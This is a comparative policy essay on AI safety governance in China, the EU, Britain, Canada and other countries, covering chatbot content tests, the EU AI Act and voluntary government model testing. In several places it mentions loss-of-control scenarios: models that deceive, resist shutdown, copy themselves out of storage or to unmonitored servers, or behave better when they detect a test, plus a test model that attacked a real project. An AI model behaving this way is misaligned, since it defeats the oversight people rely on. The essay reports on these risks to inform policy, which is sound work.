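The government emphasizes access to AI more in its documents for foreign audiences. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated 26 July, opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". Geopolitechs reports that Premier Li Qiang presented it alongside proposals for wider access, joint innovation and joint governance. The plan also calls for governments to test for risks and share information about threats, but it doesn't impose duties on Chinese developers. In July 2026, China added an action plan on AI cooperation and another on AI ethics.

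The AI sections of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, are mainly about growth. The plan's central AI programme is "AI Plus", which the State Council set out in August 2025 to spread the technology through the economy. In its proposals for the plan, the Party leadership asked officials to improve AI laws, policies, application rules and ethical standards. It also listed AI with nuclear technology, space and the deep sea as fields where China should strengthen national security.

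Scholars have circulated two proposals for a general AI law, but when Xinhua reviewed the country's AI rules in July 2026, it cited a newly amended Cybersecurity Law that now covers AI, separate regulations on deepfakes and generative AI, and technical standards. The government has mostly added AI to its existing system for policing the internet, which helps explain why its AI rules put so much emphasis on content.

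### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi devoted one of his four main points in Shanghai to risk. He called for "early warning and emergency response systems" and for measures to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end he added that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

Arcesati says that last phrase is Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, although he had raised the subject in January in a discussion of future technologies in general. In the same DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety until the end of a speech. She thinks they saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind, and that this has changed as the models approach the frontier. She is unsure whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

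It is also unclear what Xi meant. He named no threshold, deadline or responsible agency, and Arcesati sees no clear sign that the leadership worries about misalignment the way AI safety researchers do. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that took a broader view of human control, including preserving people's judgement and power. By that standard, officials who let software make their decisions could lose control even if the software followed every instruction.

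In the same passage, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably referring to American restrictions on Chinese technology. China's own standards committee weakens this complaint by putting ideology, export restrictions and public opinion under *anquan*.

The speech created no legal duties, but Chinese officials and companies will treat it as guidance. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what developers may publish. According to Lu, China's requirements for the underlying models were still modest at the time of the speech.

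### What a chatbot must do to count as safe

China's strictest AI rules apply to services that the public can use. Under the interim measures of July 2023, a provider whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC. The rules focus much less on models that companies use only internally, however capable those models are.

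TC260 explained how to do the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (February 2024). The document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

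A provider had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable. The chatbot also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set it was supposed to answer. The second limit prevented a company from passing with a chatbot that refused anything remotely political. TC260 also asked for a security assessment of the hardware and software the model depended on.

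The national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 grew out of this document. The editors of its English translation, at Georgetown University, doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers face "cutthroat competition" and replace their models quickly.

The government considers these real safety tests because it regards the Party's authority and public order as part of national security. TC260 lists false information, privacy leaks and threats to ideological security in the same paragraph. By this standard, an accurate answer can be unsafe. A chatbot that truthfully described the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would presumably fail, although it had not malfunctioned and nobody had misused it.

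### Whether safety is a cover for political control

Critics can argue that Chinese officials use the language of AI safety to justify censorship. The best evidence is that companies must keep forbidden content out of their chatbots, while the warnings about weapons and runaway AI are in voluntary frameworks. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content "the core driver" of China's binding AI rules. They add that the Party fears AI escaping human control partly because it would also escape the Party's control.

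Still, decent evidence suggests that Chinese officials are concerned about technical risk in its own right. Sheehan and Singer think the second framework was written mainly for readers in China, because officials released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week. Ten days after the release, TC260 was looking for organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk levels. Standards on labelling AI-generated content, which grew out of the first framework, are in force.

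The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI have published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, along with results from their own tests (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). Several institutions have also formed the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) treat it as the country's counterpart to an AI safety institute in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*.

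The commitment has limits. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that AGI could lead to a loss of control but gives this risk medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul safety commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

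Both motives are probably real, and the same institutions can serve both. A regulator that can hold back a chatbot over its politics could also hold one back for explaining how to culture a pathogen. Loss of control is harder to address through this system because the tests mostly examine answers. An AI agent could answer all 2,000 questions perfectly and still copy itself to another server when unmonitored.

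Chinese scholars tend to reject the idea that the safety agenda is only political. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, says the second framework brought existential risks into policy, and told China Daily, a state newspaper, that it aligns China more closely with international norms. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory sees a "major leap" from preventing particular risks to keeping the technology under human control. In China Daily's account, Wang says the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Critics who consider the agenda political could cite the same list, because it includes social stability alongside human survival. Wang's commentary also appeared on the CAC's website, so it is hardly an independent assessment.

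In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University notes that senior figures at two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek's chief executive Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie, have recently spoken in public about AGI and the need for safety evaluation. But Xiao concedes that the government has the authority while most of the expertise is in companies and universities, and that officials still need to build up their own capacity.

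Some of the worry comes from inside the Party's institutions. Weng wrote *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) as a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Weng criticises Chinese research for treating AI as an ordinary social risk and asks how to prevent an AI "Chernobyl". Weng recommends safety thresholds, planning for the worst case and backup systems that work when others fail. These are engineering precautions against accidents and don't depend on what a chatbot says about the Party.

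## The European Union: safety as a legal duty that protects people's rights

The European Union regulates AI much as it regulates lifts, toys and medical devices. Companies that sell a risky AI system must show that it meets legal requirements, and public authorities can fine them or order the system off the market. The main law is the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and aims for "a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights". "Safety" here mostly means physical safety, and lawmakers list rights separately as something else a bad product can damage.

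The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026.

### The argument for enforceable duties

The people an AI system can hurt often didn't buy it. A hospital chooses the software that reads a patient's scan, and the patient can't inspect the software. An employer chooses the program that ranks job applicants, and a rejected applicant may never learn that the program existed. Competition does little to protect either, because they aren't the customers.

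On this view, the duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm. The company that develops a system (the "provider" in the Act) knows how it trained the system and can change it. The organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") decides what to use it for and who supervises it. Both can save money by neglecting safety, so an authority needs the power to inspect and penalise them.

The argument also doesn't require agreement about the future of AI. People who disagree about whether machines could escape human control can still accept that a hospital shouldn't buy a tumour detector that misses tumours in women.

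A legal duty of safety is harder to apply to rights than to injuries. Engineers can agree on how hot a plug may get, but there is no comparable limit on how often a hiring program may wrongly reject qualified older applicants. Someone has to turn the legal principle into a technical standard, and that work is late.

### Levels of risk

The Act sorts most AI systems by what people use them for. It bans some uses outright, such as manipulating people harmfully or scoring them unfairly in ways that threaten their rights. High-risk systems are legal but have to meet detailed requirements. Lighter rules require notices telling chatbot users that they are dealing with AI, and labels on deepfakes, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) from the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Act adds almost no duties for other systems,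 such as spam filters.

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check, or because of where people use it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists employment, education, law enforcement, migration, the courts and access to essential services among these areas.

The newest bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, cover sexual images of children and realistic intimate images of real people made without their consent. Companies may not sell a system intended to produce such images. They also may not sell an ordinary image generator without reasonable safeguards if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce, even though the user who makes the image is misusing the system.

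### One system from design to market

The AI Act classes software that looks for tumours in chest scans as high-risk because medical device law already requires an outside body to check software of this kind. The Act's requirements for such products apply from 2 August 2028.

The company's duties begin during design. It must work out how the software could harm patients, reduce those risks, and train and test the software on data that meet quality criteria. If it suspects that the software misses more tumours in some ethnic groups, it may use data on patients' ethnicity to check, but only if other data, including artificial data, wouldn't work. It must delete the ethnicity data once it has corrected the bias. The company must also design the software so that a radiologist can oversee it and overrule its findings.

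The company then has to document how the software meets each requirement. It also needs a quality management system, meaning procedures for designing, testing and repairing the product. Small and medium-sized companies can fill in a simplified form, and inspectors have to accept it.

The software then goes through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets its legal requirements. A notified body, an independent organisation with official permission to inspect products, checks the software against the AI and medical requirements in the same procedure. If the software passes, the company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and can sell it throughout the EU. After that, the company must monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents.

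The transition rules leave a gap. If the company lawfully sells its first copy before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that version afterwards without meeting the new AI requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Medical device law still applies, but developers have a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes.

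A company that sells hiring software faces a much lighter check. Of the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require assessment by a notified body. Developers of the other systems assess their own products. The EU therefore requires independent inspection mainly where its older product laws already did, and relies on companies' own assessments for most of the threats to rights that the Act is distinctive for addressing. Authorities can still investigate later, and public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most of the listed systems.

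### The most capable models and loss of control

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no single use to classify, so the Act sets separate duties for its provider. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and its effects are large enough to spread through the many products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

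Companies can meet these duties by following the Code of Practice of 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe a cycle that a company must complete before it releases a model:

1. Identify the systemic risks and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
2. Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
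3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable.
4. If it isn't, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but has to justify them in a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

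Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They mention deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible sources. Their definition of "insider threats" to a company's security covers both disgruntled employees and AI models, including a model that copies itself out of secure storage.

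This definition is broader than some others because it doesn't imply that the loss of control is irreversible, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment prepared for governments, instead describes situations with no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues worry that unclear definitions could lead to false alarms. For a regulator, though, the broader definition seems more useful, because even temporary resistance to shutdown is a warning that a company should investigate.

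Unlike the rest of the Act, these duties depend on what a model can do. A frontier model can fall under the systemic-risk rules even if nobody has yet used it to harm anyone, whereas a hiring program is high-risk because of the decisions it influences, however simple the software is. The Code requires companies to consider "risks to fundamental rights" when they look for systemic risks, with discrimination and privacy among the examples. But a company must fully assess such a risk only if it concludes that the risk is systemic, whereas it must always fully assess the risk of loss of control.

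The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the rules on hiring software apply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order companies to reduce risks and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies can release a model without its approval, so it has to find problems quickly.

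The AI Office may not have the staff for that. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked for 100 people in the office's safety unit and complained that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. The Commission has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, convened a panel of 60 independent experts and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which the drafters had also requested. Lawmakers still wrote in the Omnibus that the office should get adequate staff and money.

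### From ethics to enforcement

Computer analysis of EU texts points to a similar contrast between rights and technical risk. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) covers eight documents. Four were advice from the Commission's expert group on AI, from 2019 and 2020, and the others were the AI Act, the Code of Practice and two sets of Commission guidelines.

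The researchers split each document into sentences and used BERTopic, a program that groups passages with similar meanings. It produced 227 clusters, about 14 percent of which were too incoherent to interpret. Two experts labelled the clusters separately and then agreed on 100 themes. To check the program, a legal researcher coded the Act and the expert group's ethics guidelines by hand.

The early documents concentrated on ethical AI, data governance and risks to vulnerable groups. The Act and later documents emphasised enforcement, documentation and the duties of each company in the supply chain. Risk and data protection stayed prominent throughout, while the environment and the future of work received less attention. The key themes of the ethics guidelines included rights, fairness and bias, whereas those of the Code included risk assessment, safety and security, compliance and copyright,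 but not fundamental rights.

The shift towards enforcement is real, but it is partly due to the kinds of document being compared. An expert group can't impose fines, so its advice will contain less about enforcement than a law does. The corpus also leaves out the Commission's strategy papers, so the study can't show how much weight the EU gives to economic growth.

### Competitiveness in the strategy papers

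Those papers read differently from the Act. In the AI Continent Action Plan of 9 April 2025, the Commission set out to make Europe a leader in AI through computing power, data, skills and wider use of the technology. It proposed up to five "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. The plan presents the AI Act mainly as a law that companies need help to comply with, and the Commission promised a service desk to answer their questions.

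The Apply AI Strategy of 8 October 2025 aims to get companies and public bodies to use more AI. The Commission encouraged them to take an "AI first" approach, considering AI whenever they have a problem to solve while weighing its risks. It also urged public bodies to buy European. The most prominent danger in both papers is that Europe falls behind and depends on foreign suppliers, whereas the Act focuses on the danger of people in Europe being harmed.

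The two aims are compatible if trustworthy products sell better. Germany acted on that assumption early. Its strategy of November 2018, updated in December 2020, combined competitiveness with responsible AI for the common good, and promoted "AI made in Germany" as a mark of quality. The reasoning behind the Act is similar.

France has put more weight on research, computing power and national independence since it launched its strategy in March 2018. In January 2025 it created INESIA, an institute for evaluating AI that brings together existing public bodies. INESIA has no regulatory powers, and the secretariat for defence and national security helps to run it. France therefore organises its testing of advanced models more around security than individual rights.

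Both governments were also more hesitant than the Union about binding duties for general-purpose models. In November 2023, during the negotiations over the Act, they joined Italy in proposing that developers follow codes of conduct instead. The final Act provided for a code but backed it with legal duties.

### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission brought its competitiveness agenda to the Act itself with the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal dated 19 November 2025. Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in May 2026, and it took effect six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. These are the main dates now:

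| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems for sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images; machine-readable marks on the output of older generators |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
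| 2 December 2027 | Duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready. In mid-2026, a year after the deadline for choosing authorities, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only a limited number of countries, including Ireland and Italy, had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

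Lawmakers also relaxed some duties permanently. Companies must support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough. AI in machinery will come under the machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements by August 2028.

Other changes, including the new bans, were stricter. The AI Office gained wider authority over products built on general-purpose models. Its officials can enter a company's premises, seal its records and impose daily penalties until it cooperates.

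The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the Act's core obligations and philosophy survived, and the text seems to support this. But the AI Act's protections for job applicants don't yet apply, so someone whom a hiring program unfairly rejects today has to rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data.

### Whether the rules hold back European AI

Critics say the EU is regulating an industry it has barely built. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. This uncertainty is especially worrying for start-ups, which can't afford to redesign a product if a late standard differs from what they expected.

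The Commission replies that clear rules give people and businesses confidence in AI, and that it can reduce paperwork without reducing protection. But it has become more accommodating. When companies were asking for a delay in July 2025, the Commission refused "at this time", as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports, but it proposed a delay four months later.

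The critics' best evidence is the European Union's own admission in the Omnibus that delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities caused "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". This supports the complaint about uncertainty more than the claim that the duties themselves are too strict.

Some evidence also counts against the critics. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists two European developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, among the first signatories, so both evidently found the Code tolerable. But signing is only weak evidence of approval, because the European Commission offers signatories simpler compliance, and a company that refuses must still obey the Act.

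The high-risk duties have never applied, so they can't have imposed direct compliance costs on products already on sale, though they may have discouraged investors who expected them. In his September 2024 report to the Commission on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi blamed burdensome technology rules, but also scarce venture capital and a fragmented market. Removing the AI Act would not fix the last two. The rules probably slow some European companies, but nobody has convincingly separated their effect from that of Europe's other disadvantages.

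## Britain, Canada and others: a government able to test advanced AI itself

Since 2023 the British government has employed its own scientists to test the most advanced AI models, often before release. No British law obliges a company to take part. Canada, Japan, Singapore and Australia have set up similar institutes, and South Korea has both an institute and a binding AI law. The idea behind all of them is that officials who can't measure a danger themselves have to rely on what companies tell them.

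Britain's main strategy document, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, is mostly about growth. The government's current position on risk comes from a ministerial statement of 12 October 2026 and an announcement by the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November. It is due to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

### Why companies should not be the only judges

A company that has spent heavily on training a model loses money every week it delays the launch. Its employees write the safety tests, run them and decide which results to publish. Even honest employees may give the model the benefit of the doubt. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the British institute, argued in October 2023 that the country shouldn't rely on AI companies marking their own homework. The current AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament much the same in *Artificial Intelligence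 Policy* (2026): "We cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies."

Governments also know things that companies don't. A developer testing whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent can't see classified research on where such attempts usually fail, and probably shouldn't be able to.

Stricter policies need the same expertise. Officials cannot enforce a law against releasing models above some level of hacking ability unless they can measure that ability.

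The main weakness of government testing is the state of the science. The institute told Burnham in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Testers can show that a model is dangerous by getting it to carry out a serious cyberattack, but two weeks of failed attempts show much less, because a more skilful person might succeed, or the model might have detected the test and behaved better than usual.

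### From the Bletchley summit to the Action Plan

Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not. Several leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release, and Sunak turned an existing taskforce into the AI Safety Institute to do the testing.

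The institute has outlasted the government that created it. Burnham, whose Labour Party was in opposition in 2023, gave Sunak credit for it during an appearance before MPs on 30 November 2026, according to the transcript in Liam Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In the United States, by contrast, Trump cancelled Biden's testing requirement on his first day back in office.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak organise the summit, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for Keir Starmer's Labour government, which published it on 13 January 2025. Most of its 50 recommendations concern computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. Clifford wanted the government to keep expanding the institute, but he also wanted regulators to report every year on how they had enabled innovation with AI. The main danger described in the plan is that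 Britain will end up using AI that others build and control. The European Commission expresses a similar fear in its strategy papers.

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee complained that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

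### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, four months before the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the American equivalent. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration on inclusive and ethical AI.

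The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Software that unfairly rejects female job applicants is therefore a matter for equality law and the data protection regulator. By contrast, hiring software is one of the central cases covered by the EU's AI Act.

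Kyle kept the work on loss of control. The institute still studies whether models could evade oversight or copy themselves, and it funds alignment research. This is usually called safety work, so the new name describes only part of what the institute does.

Officials still use "security" this broadly. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) seems to be mostly about hackers, but it also lists loss of control among the threats to hospitals and utilities, and defines the term as a situation in which "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight".

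Other parts of government deal with some of the social harms. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) took credit for a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and for announcing a social media ban for under-16s. These measures restrict particular uses and services, but they don't give anyone the job of checking the most advanced models for bias before release, which is probably the clearest loss from the change of name.

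By late 2026 British ministers were using the word "safety" again, although the institute is still called the AI Security Institute. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham promises to put "AI safety" at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

### What the institute can and cannot require

Before launching a model, a developer typically gives the institute's staff access to it, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. The testers set it tasks in areas such as hacking and biology to see how much it could help an attacker. They also try to get past its safeguards with prompts, and check whether it exceeds its instructions when it works as an agent. They report their findings to the company, which decides what to fix. The tests can go wrong, as one did in July 2026 when a model attacked a real software project.

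The institute has more than 100 technical specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call it "highly effective". They note that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and recruited top technical people despite paying less than the private sector.

But all of this depends on companies' goodwill. The institute can't make a company hand over a model, disclose an incident, fix a flaw or delay a launch. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says the institute "is not a regulator". When Narayan addressed developers in October, he could only appeal to them: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

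Cavanaugh and Camilleri also write that the institute's access to unreleased models has been under threat. Narayan confirmed in October that ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep it. Talks took place at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, and at the UN General Assembly in New York. The talks evidently succeeded, because the institute was soon evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

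The episode is awkward for a policy meant to free Britain from relying on companies' word. The British government has the expertise to test models, but foreign companies own most of them, and the US government apparently has some influence over who gets early access.

### The measures of October 2026

Narayan's October statement was largely about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. He told Parliament that the government had to prepare for serious incidents in which agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". The cyber defences were the furthest along of the measures he announced. In two pilot programmes, government staff had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. He urgently extended this work.

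Incident response was much less developed. Narayan promised a specialist team for major incidents involving agents, but officials were still "developing our plans" for how the government should respond.

It makes sense to plan for this. If an AI agent got into several hospital networks overnight, someone would need to know which systems to disconnect, whether the developer could shut the agent down and who had the authority to order it. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

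Ministers were also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the bill sets stricter standards against hacking for health, energy and water providers, extends them to data centres, and gives organisations 24 hours to report a serious attack. Narayan wanted to look at how the same regime could cover loss of control and near misses. That would help officials learn from a near miss at a hospital, but the main duties would still fall on the hospital rather than the company that built the agent. The amendment that Burnham promised on 30 November instead concerned a review of whether the rules should apply to government services.

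Narayan also said Britain would use its expertise in hardware to explore ways to verify companies' claims about how they develop and run their systems.

The government sounded more alarmed by the end of November. AI tools had probably helped attackers break into the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He also read out part of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which the institute's directors described the growing risks. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They were also unsure whether AI would come to build more capable AI without any human involvement.

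Burnham responded by calling for international agreement on four "guardrails":

- People can direct AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier models, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, so the British approach remained voluntary.

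### Canada's trust strategy

Canadian ministers call trust the "north star" of AI for All, their June 2026 strategy, and their argument for safety is mainly economic. They argue that people won't use technology they think is dangerous, so protecting them will speed up adoption, which will make the country richer. The government reports that only 12 percent of businesses were using AI in 2024–25, and wants 60 percent to use it by 2034. It also cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and notes that half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity.

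This reasoning gives even a government whose priority is growth a reason to spend money on safety. But people should trust only systems that deserve it, and a government can also raise trust by promoting AI well. AI for All includes a large programme to teach people about the technology. *AI strategy includes few measures to head off harms, critics warn* (Osman, 2026) quotes Helen Hayes of Simon Fraser University, who objected that such teaching "doesn't actually address whether those AI systems were designed responsibly".

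Sovereignty is the other main concern. Ministers worry that Canada relies on computing platforms that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw. They plan a public supercomputer by 2031 and domestic cloud services, and they want to keep Canadian developers such as Cohere in the country.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute gets C$50 million, far less than the extra C$700 million for a fund that gives smaller companies access to Canadian computing. Ministers also promise a certification scheme for trustworthy products and say they will work with frontier companies on cyber and national security threats. They don't name loss of control as a risk, though they come closest when they praise LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI that can oversee other companies' agents.

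The government plans to take shares in promising Canadian AI companies through a separate C$500 million fund. This creates a possible conflict of interest, because the government could then own part of a company whose models its institute evaluates.

Critics mostly thought the protections were vague. Taylor Owen, who sat on the government's own AI task force, called the document "an AI adoption strategy" and pointed out that its plans for computing power were far more specific than its plans for safety. Melissa Lantsman, the Conservative deputy leader, said the promised safety and security was "nowhere to be found in the documents", as CP24 (2026) reported. By contrast, the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) describes the strategy as making security and safety "paramount".

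Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor, couldn't tell who in government had to carry out Canada's AI strategy, or by when. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* reports that ministers gave no estimate of how many jobs AI might eliminate, no environmental standards for data centres, and no firm commitment to regulate AI companies beyond two promised bills on privacy and online harm. DLA Piper's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026) found nothing on police use of AI, and no sign that ministers would revive a general AI law.

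Some of the criticism was soon out of date, because the government had introduced an online safety bill, C-34, by 12 June, about a week after the strategy. Public pressure for such a bill had grown after news reports that the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February had exchanged worrying messages with ChatGPT. The complaint about frontier models is harder to answer, because the strategy gives the institute money to evaluate models but no power to demand them.

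### Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia

Other governments have built institutes of the same kind, often with British help. The table shows where four of them stood in early 2026.

| Country | Main strategy or law | Dangers named | Testing body | Is testing voluntary? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act (May 2025) and AI Basic Plan (December 2025) | Crime, leaks of personal data, copyright infringement | Japan AI Safety Institute, since February 2024 | Yes |
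| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force since 22 January 2026) | Harm to life, safety and basic rights from "high-impact" uses; risks from the largest models | Korean AI Safety Institute, since November 2024 | Partly: developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks themselves |
| Singapore | National AI Strategy 2.0 (December 2023) and a framework for AI agents (January 2026) | Agents that make mistakes, act without permission, leak data or disrupt other systems | Singapore AI Safety Institute, since 2024 | Yes |
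| Australia | National AI Plan (December 2025) | Online abuse such as deepfakes, harm to consumers and workers | Australian AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2025 | Yes |

Japan's law has no penalties. Its government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, and it expects them to cooperate. Australia's government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, but its later National AI Plan relies on existing laws and the new institute instead. Singapore's framework is voluntary, although its officials were early to write detailed advice on agents, such as limiting what an agent can access and deciding in advance when a person must approve its actions.

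South Korea is the exception. A developer whose model exceeds a computing threshold must identify and reduce its risks and have a system for handling safety incidents. The duty is fairly mild, since the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly US$20,000) and the government promised to impose none for at least the first year. The law also leaves the assessment to the developer, so it doesn't by itself solve the problem of companies judging their own models.

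### Testing without a veto

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. If the British institute found that a new model could take over a hospital's network, and the developer disagreed and launched on schedule, officials could warn hospitals and complain in public, but they couldn't stop the launch. The committee's MPs, most of them from the governing party, list ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Among them, the government has no legal right to see a model and no power to halt a release, and developers have no duty to report incidents. The MPs recommend a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

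Even companies that voluntarily share information can still withhold some of it. Byrne, the committee's chair, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

The government replies that expertise has to come first. In his October speech, Narayan said that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills "achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them". Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors at first. By the same reasoning, a ban on dangerous AI models would achieve little if nobody in government could recognise them.

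The history is relevant, but it supports the committee's position at least as well. Those four inspectors had a legal right to enter a working mill, while the institute has no equivalent right to examine a model.

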